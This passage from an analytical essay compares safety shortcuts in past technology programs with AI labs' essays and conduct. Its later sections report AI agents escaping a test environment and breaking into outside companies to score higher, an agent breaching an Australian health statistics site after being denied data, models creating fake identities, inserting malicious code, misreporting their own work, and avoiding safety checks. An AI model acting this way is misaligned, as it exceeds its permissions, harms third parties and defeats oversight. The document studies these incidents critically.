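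The agency's conflict of interest went beyond publicity, because it had been investigating accidents that its own mistakes might have caused. After Senator Bronson Cutting died in a crash in 1935, the president of TWA told a Senate inquiry that the government's radio beam had been off while the pilot searched for it in fog. Time's *Safety Search* also reports an investigator's estimate that flying was five times safer than in 1927. He gave most of the credit to the airlines, which were spending heavily on safety equipment while losing money.

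In 1938 Congress created a separate Air Safety Board. The following year nine passengers died, about one for every 81 million passenger-miles, according to Time's *Safety Upstairs* (1940). President Roosevelt abolished the board in June 1940, after 15 months without an accident, and four fatal crashes followed before Time published *Confession*. The timing suggests that independent investigators had helped, but four crashes are too few to prove it, particularly when air travel was growing fast.

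### A pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They expected the method to transform their field and have important practical uses. Some also worried they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe.

In July 1974, Paul Berg, David Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method for recombining DNA and had a great deal to gain from its rapid use. Researchers appear to have respected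 the pause.

The next February, 155 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, 21 of them came from the news media. The organizers invited mainly scientists who were using the method or planning to, along with experts on its hazards. On the last day, the participants voted overwhelmingly, by show of hands, to let most experiments proceed if researchers contained the risk. Experiments that seemed more dangerous needed more protection, both from the laboratory and from weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. The participants postponed a few of the most dangerous experiments.

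A biologist had to arrange containment before starting an experiment, whereas the company at Lagoona Beach could build first and settle the safety questions later.

In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made the recommendations binding on the scientists it funded, then relaxed the rules within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. Nobody has traced a disease outbreak to this work, and diabetics were using human insulin made by modified bacteria in the 1980s. We cannot tell from the outcome whether the precautions prevented an accident or were never needed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later thought the fears had been greatly exaggerated.

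Other critics objected that scientists had judged their own work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. The organizers kept the recordings for archival use and proposed that nobody copy or distribute them. They also dropped a section on monitoring compliance from the final statement because the participants had not discussed it and it applied mainly to American institutions. However, they attached an outline of how monitoring might work.

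The scientists also gave up little by pausing. The pause lasted about seven months and affected a few kinds of laboratory work, and nobody had yet built a factory or promised customers a product. Stopping might have been much harder five years later, when several of the scientists had companies.

### One technology under two national visions

The United States and South Korea adopted similar nuclear technology, but American officials promised to contain its dangers while South Korea's leaders promised "atoms for development". In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim find that these visions led the two countries to respond very differently to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the antinuclear movement.

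Liability law is one measure of the difference. In 1975 South Korea limited compensation for a nuclear accident to about $6.2 million, while the American limit was $560 million, 90 times as much. Average income in the United States was about 12 times as high, so poverty does not explain the whole gap. By 2001 South Korea had raised its limit to 50 billion won, or roughly $40 million, but the American total had reached about $10 billion.

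These figures measure how much of the cost each government expected victims to bear, not how safely anyone designed or ran a reactor. South Korea has not had an accident like Three Mile Island. The American image of careful regulation could also mislead, since the Atomic Energy Commission hid its failed cooling tests.

The two countries also had different political systems. South Korea was under authoritarian rule until 1987, so opponents could not easily use the courts, the press or elections. In 1988 its newly assertive parliament questioned the safety of two planned reactors, and the government invited international experts to review them independently. Officials still pursued nuclear development, but they now had to answer their critics. Democracy may therefore explain some of what Jasanoff and Kim attribute to the national vision.

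### Other explanations for the shortcuts

Some of the worst nuclear practices took place without any promise to the public. The plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, had no containment buildings. In December 1949 the government secretly released radioactive iodine there to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants. These cases, like the explosion of the Soviet R-16 missile at Baikonur, show that shortcuts can happen without a hopeful vision, but they don't rule out hope as a contributing cause elsewhere.

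International rivalry mattered at Hanford and Baikonur, and it hurried the early reactor program and Apollo. But Rickover accepted delays while building submarines for the same Cold War. Rivalry made speed valuable, but it did not determine whether a program would give up safety to get it.

Deadlines explain when people took shortcuts better than hope does. NASA was weeks from a launch when the Apollo 1 crew died, and the Shuttle's schedule left no time to study damaged seals. The scientists at Asilomar, who chose caution, had no launch date. Yet Indonesia's spraying and the internet's weak passwords lasted for years with no fixed deadline. Deadlines also often come from promises, as the Shuttle's did.

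Lack of money could explain the shortcuts in the Shuttle program, at TEPCO and in the American cooling research. It does not explain the Apollo fire, because NASA's funding was then near its peak. The airlines of the 1920s were also short of money, but they wanted stricter rules because frightened customers would not buy tickets. Money problems seem most dangerous when safety adds to a program's costs without bringing in customers or support.

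In several cases, secrecy let officials escape the consequences of bad decisions. The naval reactor program was also secret, but Rickover's outside reviewers could see what the public could not. Secrecy probably does the most harm when it also keeps information from people with the knowledge and authority to object. In aviation and Japan's nuclear industry, officials kept secrets partly to protect the promise of the technology, so hope and secrecy were not entirely separate causes.

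The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a different explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which began with a study of Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully anticipate and are so tightly linked that a problem spreads before anyone understands it. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of parts. Adding 20 backup devices raises that to 7,140, so safety equipment can create new ways to fail. Rickover similarly warned that adding complexity to compensate for a weak design makes it less reliable.

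Perrow's theory fits Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck and the situation misled well-trained people. It fits Challenger less well, because engineers had already identified the faulty joint and warned against launching. The theory also explains accidents, whereas a shortcut is a decision, whether or not an accident follows. Perrow thought some complex systems were less hopeless than others. In his view, airlines had become safer partly because their accidents were visible and killed influential people, which is consistent with what followed the deaths of Rockne and Cutting.

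### The trouble with studying disasters

Historians know most about the programs that failed. If 90 of 100 large technology programs made grand promises because they needed public money, and every program had a 10% chance of disaster, we would expect nine disasters among those 90 and one among the other ten. Someone who studied only the ten disasters would find that nine of the programs had made grand promises, even though the promises did not affect the risk.

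Programs that had accidents also often leave fuller records than those that didn't. After an accident, investigators can compel people to testify and hand over their memos. A program that took the same shortcut without an accident may leave only a few papers in an archive. If Challenger had landed safely, Roger Boisjoly's warning about the O-rings might have stayed in a filing cabinet, along with warnings about faults that never caused harm.

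The naval reactors program and the Asilomar conference pose the opposite problem, because they are famous for being strict. They show that ambitious people can be careful, but not how often they are. A fair estimate would need a sample of programs chosen before anyone knew how they turned out.

### Comparing the cases

The last column of the table gives the most likely effect of the hopeful vision on safety decisions. These entries are judgments, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

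| Program | Promise | Independence of the safety judge | Who bore the harm | Visibility and reversibility | Likely effect of the vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power reactors, 1954–61 | Abundant electricity | Low: the promoter licensed them, with outside advice | Neighbors | Sudden; contamination lasts | Mixed: early permits, but more open reviews |
| US emergency cooling, 1966–74 | Cheap power and the breeder | Low: same agency | Neighbors | Hidden until an accident | More shortcuts |
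| Japanese reactors | Complete safety | Low: close ties to industry | Neighbors | Hidden, then sudden and lasting | More shortcuts, along with money |
| South Korean reactors | National development | Low at first, later some outside review | Neighbors | Sudden; contamination lasts | Unclear |
| Apollo | The Moon by 1970 and a safe return | Partial: managers decided | Astronauts | Public; deaths irreversible | Mixed: haste, then careful repairs |
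| Space Shuttle | Cheap, routine flights | Low: programs funded safety staff | Astronauts | Ambiguous warnings, then public deaths | More shortcuts, along with money |
| Green Revolution seeds | An end to hunger | Partial: governments ran trials | Farmers and villagers | Slow; lost varieties irreversible | Faster, and largely justified |
| Indonesian rice spraying | Self-sufficiency in rice | Low: officials promoted the sprays | Farmers and villagers | Slow; pest damage partly reversible | More shortcuts |
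| Early internet | Free exchange and self-government | Low: engineers and companies decided | Users | Scattered; often repairable | Lighter rules; little clear effect on design |
| Naval reactors | Military power; civilian power at Shippingport | Partial: one chief, with outside review | Crews and ports | Sudden; potentially lasting | Little; strict for other reasons |
| Early aviation | Fast mail and travel | Low until 1938, then high for two years | Passengers and crews | Public; deaths irreversible | Mixed: more rules, but secret findings |
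| Recombinant DNA | New biology and medicine | Low: researchers judged themselves | Researchers first, then the public | Hard to see; possibly irreversible | More caution |
| Hanford and the R-16 | None to the public | Low | Neighbors; technicians | Secret; deaths irreversible | None: shortcuts without a vision |

How much a program promised does not predict whether it was strict or lax about safety. Formally independent oversight is a better predictor within a single program, as aviation's record before and after 1938 suggests, but Rickover and the biologists at Asilomar were strict without much of it. The Apollo fire and Rockne's death helped bring about reform, but such visible harm did not prevent the loss of either shuttle.

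The cases differ most clearly in whether the people in charge could stop without risking much. The biologists had little invested, Rickover had the backing of Congress, and after the Apollo fire NASA still had almost three years until its deadline. For the Shuttle's managers, TEPCO and the Atomic Energy Commission in 1970, a long pause threatened the program or the claims they had made for it. Hope seems to have done most harm where promoters had already based a schedule, a budget or an assurance of safety on it.

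This pattern could easily be a coincidence. The 13 rows cover only six broad technologies, and several of the nuclear cases involve the same agency and even the same people. If a yes-or-no factor had no connection to safety and a 50% chance of matching the outcome in each technology, it would match all six one time in 64. Anyone who tried 20 unrelated factors like this would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

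## What the AI labs' essays promise and how they treat risk

In the autumn of 2024, the heads of two frontier labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, published essays about how AI could transform human life. Both have written more since, and executives at Meta and Microsoft have published their own visions. In earlier programs, hope seems to have done the most harm where promoters had already tied it to a schedule, a budget or an assurance of safety. These essays contain dates and a few assurances. They also contain warnings of serious dangers, as did the atomic-age speeches that paired hope with dread.

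### Altman's promise of abundance

Altman posted *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he predicted that everyone would have a team of AI assistants, that education and health care would improve, and that AI would help solve problems such as climate change. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). Three thousand days would end in December 2032, but Altman said it might take longer.

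He expected AI to disrupt the labor market, though more slowly than most people feared. He also warned that if AI remained scarce, people might fight wars over it and the rich might keep it for themselves. His answer to these dangers of building too little AI was to produce more chips and energy, and he did not propose any rules, tests or delays.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman expected that 2026 would bring AI systems that could reach new insights and that 2027 might bring robots that could do useful physical work. Intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and by 2035 people might be starting to colonize space. The first prediction held up well. By January 2026, Amodei was reporting that models had begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems.

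Altman was also more direct about safety in this essay. He wrote that because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, even a small flaw in its behavior could do a great deal of harm. He suggested that the industry first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not explain how anyone would know that the problem was solved, or what OpenAI would do if superintelligence arrived before then. Near the end he wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within grasp, echoing Lewis Strauss's promise about nuclear electricity.

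### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI". He defined this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. After it arrived, people might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and live to about 150.

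His central guess was that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in that time, yet very skeptical of 100 years in a single year, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Both views can be right if there is a fixed delay at the start. Suppose the first experiments take τ years, after which research runs s times as fast as today. Progress after T years is then

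s × (T − τ).

With a two-year delay and a speedup (s) of 125, there would be no progress in the first year but 1,000 years' worth by the end of the tenth.

Barkett thinks such numbers make a speculative vision feel calculated, and describes their range as 10 to 1,000 times the present pace. A thousand years of progress in five to ten years is actually 100 to 200 times the present pace. Barkett's criticism is still partly fair, because nobody has measured either the delay or the speed.

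Amodei also described a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20% a year. He said this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, income per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's was about $13,000 in 2024, so only the ten-year end of his range is roughly right. If population grew by 2.5% a year, catching up would take about 12 years.

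He was much less confident about politics and saw "no strong reason" to expect AI to favor democracy or peace. He wanted democratic countries to gain a lead by "scaling quickly" and keeping advanced chips from their rivals, then share AI's benefits with countries that joined them. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace.

In the essay, Amodei treated regulation mostly as a source of delay. He thought regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in about two months instead of nine. He also listed nuclear power among the technologies that "regulations or misplaced fears" had held back, but left out the trust the nuclear industry lost through its own secrecy. He made no commitment that an outsider could check, but he called the risks of AI the only thing standing between humanity and the future he described. As in the earlier waiting model, that belief is a strong reason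 to spend money on safety.

### From transparency rules to slowing down

*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei's next major essay, concentrated on the dangers. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He named five dangers. The AI systems might have hostile goals, terrorists might use them to cause destruction, and a dictator or company might use them to seize power. They might also cause mass unemployment, or change the world so quickly that societies became unstable.

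He still wanted governments to start with limited rules, writing that regulation could destroy economic value or backfire. He thought they should wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" before doing much more. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his view that transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety practices, were the right place to start.

By June, Amodei was asking for stricter rules. He published *Policy on the AI Exponential* together with a proposal in which Anthropic said transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". According to The Decoder, outside testers would have to check advanced models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed. Amodei cited the Federal Aviation Administration as an example, which does the kind of work airline leaders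 asked the government to take on in the 1920s. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also proposed wage insurance and a larger social safety net.

Three months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and a group of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

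He still believed that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036, the same years he had given in 2024 for an aggressive timeline. The promise and its dates stayed about the same while the rules he wanted became much stricter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bigger promise always makes its author more tolerant of risk.

Amodei also explained that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models show such behavior, and he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. By the earlier formula for a program that an accident would end, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than four percentage points, assuming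 fifty years of benefits. Amodei did not say how large a reduction he expected.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on how quickly AI can be used to build better AI. He called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believed companies could build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he wrote, "we would stop". He did not specify what evidence would change the company's mind or who would judge it. Critics could also object that a pause has gone from premature in 2023 to infeasible in 2026.

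The two essays do contain commitments that outsiders can check. In September Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and in November he reported that they had started work. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumed six more generations of models, for which the waits would total 84 days. The real delay could be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and a small first step.

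A deeper disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei wrote that with the right choices, people could make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), who works at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants companies to pause while governments negotiate an international agreement.

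### Visions from Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, posted a much shorter statement on "personal superintelligence" on 30 July 2025. He promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with rivals who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts. He thought the rest of the decade would probably be decisive. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download. He did not mention a test, a date or a regulator, so it would be hard to show that Meta had broken its word.

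Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025. He promised expert medical diagnosis, an AI companion for everyone who wanted one, and cheap, plentiful clean energy before 2040. He rejected the idea of a race and argued for AI with limited independence, aimed at particular problems, but he did not define the limits precisely enough for anyone to verify them. He also admitted that nobody had given him a reassuring answer about how to control a system designed to keep getting smarter, which is unusual in an essay announcing that a company will build superintelligence.

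Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has made similar promises in interviews. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that AI might help end all disease within about a decade, and that he worried competition could lead companies to neglect safety.

### Barkett's four operations

Barkett compares *The Intelligence Age* with *Machines of Loving Grace* and finds the same four rhetorical moves in both. The writers deny being prophets while making prophecies, present AI's arrival as inevitable, admit risks but remain just as optimistic, and imply that their companies are indispensable. Because the two companies are rivals with reasons to sound different, Barkett suspects that something about their position pushes their leaders to write the same kind of essay.

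The evidence for the first operation comes mainly from Amodei, who described an end to most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. He first explained why he had avoided writing about AI's benefits. He thought market forces would bring many of them anyway, so he could do more good by working on the risks. He also thought praise for AI from an AI company could look like propaganda. He disliked leaders who sounded like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he thought science-fiction language made people take the subject less seriously.

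The contrast is real, but Amodei had objected to leaders who expect to save the world by themselves, not to describing a better world. He also warned that his predictions could easily be wrong and hoped a group of experts would write a better version. Barkett quotes him as calling the prophetic attitude "quasi-religious", but his words in 2024 were "essentially religious terms". He used "quasi-religious" in 2026 to criticize people who treat AI doom as certain. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* finds a similar posture in his 2026 essay, where he presented himself as the adult in the room.

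The first operation, disowning prophecy, is much harder to find in Altman's essay. Barkett relies on a passage in which Altman admits that AI "will not be an entirely positive story" before turning to its tremendous upside, but this only acknowledges a risk. Barkett also calls the passage Altman's single concession to risk, although Altman also warns about wars and an AI that serves only the rich.

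Both essays do make AI's arrival sound inevitable. Altman described a "path to the Intelligence Age" and summed up decades of contested research as "deep learning worked". Amodei wrote that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derailed everything. But he also wrote that an "eternal 1991", his phrase for a world in which democracies keep the upper hand, was "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", so Barkett goes too far in treating it as a forecast.

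Amodei's 2026 essays complicate this analysis. In January he still described the transition as "turbulent and inevitable", but by September he was treating its speed as a choice for companies and governments. The two later essays also consider slower alternatives. Amodei discusses a pause and gives his reasons for rejecting it, so opponents can dispute them.

Barkett distinguishes the first operation from ordinary hedging by asking whether an admission of uncertainty narrows the claims that follow it. A similar test, applied to admissions of risk, is useful for the third operation. Altman's 2024 essay mostly fails this test because the risks do not change his conclusion. Amodei's essay passes in places, because his doubts about politics lead him to make weaker predictions about it than about biology. His call to slow down passes more clearly, since the dangers changed what he wanted companies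 to do. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei still begins by asserting that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

The fourth operation fits the 2024 essays less well. If market forces will deliver AI's benefits anyway, nobody needs Anthropic in particular to provide them. Barkett finds no mention of competitors, but Amodei dedicated his essay to the winners of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, two of whom work for Google DeepMind.

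In Part 2, Amodei said openly that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they believed its existence could make AI safer overall. People who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice. He called this a "race to the top" and acknowledged its main difficulty, which is that it works best when Anthropic is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

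Two essays are also weak evidence that a company's position produces this kind of writing. Amodei and his co-founders worked at OpenAI before they started Anthropic, so the essays' similarities may come from a shared background. Zuckerberg named Meta and criticized its rivals, which suggests that a company head can promise superintelligence without hiding the commercial competition. Barkett studies the texts and not their effects, so the analysis cannot show whether the hopes in the essays led anyone at either company to skip a test.

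### Manifestos and the rules they favor

Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for a connection between visions of AI and the rules their supporters want. They chose one text from each of three groups and compared how the writers imagined the future, society, technology and people's ability to steer it. The texts were from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023); and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies how AI harms marginalized communities.

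The institute that fears extinction wants governments to halt AI development or strictly limit it, and to have an "off switch" ready. Andreessen expects technology to solve every material problem and treats regulation as an enemy of progress. He wrote that preventing AI from saving lives would be "a form of murder", which goes further than Norman Borlaug's claim that delay would be criminal. The third group wants communities to help design technology and to be free to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three narrow the range of policies that seem reasonable. They argue for more practical regulation.

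Andreessen's manifesto is the most hopeful of the three and the most hostile to rules, which fits the suspicion that utopian visions make people more tolerant of risk. But he is an investor, not the head of a frontier lab, and one text cannot represent everyone who is optimistic about AI. Amodei also promises enormous benefits, while asking for government power to block dangerous models. Their attitudes to risk seem to depend less on how much good they expect than on whether they think a disaster could prevent it.

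### Whether hopeful essays help people cooperate

Amodei argued in 2024 that fear was not enough to motivate people, and that they needed a shared goal to help them "rise above their squabbles". This is a reasonable argument if rival companies would all lose the same future in a disaster. Suppose that racing ahead would bring a company an extra private gain of g but raise the chance of disaster by r, and that a disaster would destroy benefits the company values at B. The company does better by holding back when

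r × B > g.

A more hopeful vision raises B, the shared benefits, which makes holding back more attractive. With r at 2% and g at 15, the company would race if B were 500 but hold back if B were 1,000. However, a grand vision can also raise g, the prize for winning the race. If r stays at 2% and g is always 3% of B, the company will race however large B becomes. A more hopeful vision therefore encourages restraint only if the company cares more about the shared benefits than about the profit and power that would go to the winner.

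In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) gives reasons to think the potential private gain is very large. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. It was also ahead of its rivals, so a slowdown might protect its lead. Karpf argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, an industry should not be left to police itself, and nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. Amodei might agree with much of this, since he wants legislation that would bind his own company. But he also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let companies work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is unlikely to reassure readers who suspect his motives.

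A hopeful essay can also make readers less careful. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when the default was for things to go badly. In the experiments on nuclear power and AI, people who read about a technology's benefits tended to see less risk or want less regulation, which gives this worry some support. Nobody appears to have tested these essays, though, and an essay that describes both benefits and dangers might affect readers differently from the one-sided texts in those experiments.

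The people who would live with the results also have little part in writing the essays. Barkett points out that both 2024 essays describe poor countries as major beneficiaries of AI, although people there had no say in what the companies should build or which risks were acceptable. If company heads published nothing, those people would still have no say, and the companies' goals would be harder to see. Publishing a plan at least lets others criticize it. Häggström could attack the 14-day wait because Amodei had specified its length, whereas Altman's plan to solve alignment first included no comparable figure for critics to dispute.

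## Whether the labs' conduct fits the historical pattern

The labs' many recent safety decisions, including the 14-day wait that Häggström attacked, are better evidence of their risk tolerance than the essays. In the earlier programs, trouble often began when promoters judged the safety of their own work, approved work before settling known questions, hid bad news or made commitments they could not easily keep. The labs have done some of these things, but they have also paused training and shelved a model weeks before its planned release.

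### Who judges safety

The United States has no agency that licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, so the labs mostly write their own safety rules and can rewrite them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Under that commitment, the company had to show it was ready before continuing.

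Anthropic revised the policy in 2024 and 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pause commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company also turned some planned safeguards, including a demanding security standard called RAND Security Level 4, into recommendations for the whole industry. The company did not lower any protection already in place. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy provides for published risk reports and outside reviews of them.

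Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The company argued that falling behind would be bad for safety because less careful rivals might take the lead.

That argument can be correct, but it depends heavily on what a lab thinks of its rivals. Suppose that the leading lab's next model has a chance a of causing a disaster, and that a pause would lower this to b. If the lab pauses, a rival takes the lead with probability q, and the rival's model has a chance c of causing a disaster. Assuming that only the leader's model matters, pausing is safer when

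(1 − q)b + qc < a.

If a lab estimates the chance of disaster at 10% if it continues, 6% if it pauses and its rival doesn't take the lead, and 12% if it pauses and the rival does, it should pause unless the rival has more than a two-in-three chance of taking the lead. If the lab instead thinks the rival's model has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, it should pause only if the rival has less than a one-in-six chance of taking the lead. Every lab that considers its rivals reckless can therefore justify continuing, and the rivals can reason the same way.

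In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's voluntary promises worthless. By dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic weakened a safeguard that its own experts had designed. The shortcut would have been more serious if Anthropic had dropped the commitment just as it was due to pause, but the reasons it gave were about competitors and regulation in general.

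The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 actions that AI models took without permission during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved an OpenAI model. Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence encourages other companies to admit outside evaluators, much as Anthropic has.

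These outsiders can inspect and criticize, but the company still decides what to do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special share. Together with employees, the founders can overrule the trust meant to protect the company's public mission. He thinks the trust looks well suited to general governance but not to AI safety.

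### Approval before proof

An AI model can do harm before its release, unlike a reactor, which cannot melt down while it is under construction. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

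After the incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter security requirements, and restarted one on 28 August. According to its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it internally. This is stricter than the Atomic Energy Commission's two-step licensing because the company requires some evidence before the dangerous work starts, instead of only before a public release.

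On 7 August OpenAI said it could not "rule out" that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level of concern in the cyber section of its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded testing and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Unlike NASA's managers, who had treated uncertainty about cold O-rings as a reason to launch, OpenAI became more cautious because it was uncertain.

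OpenAI then decided that Astra did reach the critical level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. It began releasing the model on 3 September, first to selected organizations and soon afterward to paying customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers could use the strongest cyber functions. OpenAI appears to have deliberately accepted a known danger and added protections, but outsiders mostly have to trust its judgment that those protections were sufficient.

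Later that month OpenAI canceled the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the work it had permission to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

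This is strong evidence against the idea that the labs always put their promises ahead of their test results. OpenAI gave up a flagship release in a competitive market because of results that nobody outside the company could have forced it to act on. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for this but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. One good decision does not show what OpenAI would do if the evidence were less clear or it needed the money more.

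### Reporting bad news

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get restricted data from one government institute, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read some internal files and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

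Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of test and training runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, another 29 days later, at an address for tips from the public. The agency did not notice the message until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

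OpenAI may not have known about the breach for much of the first 54 days, so that delay was mainly a failure of monitoring. The next 29 days are harder to defend, because other intruders could have used the flaw while the government was unaware of it. OpenAI also started releasing Astra during those 29 days, so customers were deciding whether to trust the new model without knowing about a relevant failure. The timeline does not show that the release delayed the warning. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI took too long to reveal the incident, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

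OpenAI was still more open than the Atomic Energy Commission had been about its failed cooling tests. It searched its own records, told Australia without waiting for someone else to find the breach, and disclosed the Hugging Face attack itself. It was slow, and perhaps careless, but the documents do not establish that it was trying to protect its image.

Anthropic has also disclosed failures. When it applied to sell shares to the public in October, it reported that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that one model gained administrator access, changed system settings and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. But it warned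 that models were getting better at avoiding some safety checks, which could make their alignment harder to measure.

### Promises that became payments

Anthropic's securities filing shows how expectations about AI have turned into financial obligations. Mills reports that the company has committed about $750 billion to computing, while Mowshowitz puts the total near $800 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, and failing to meet some obligations could put the company in default on others.

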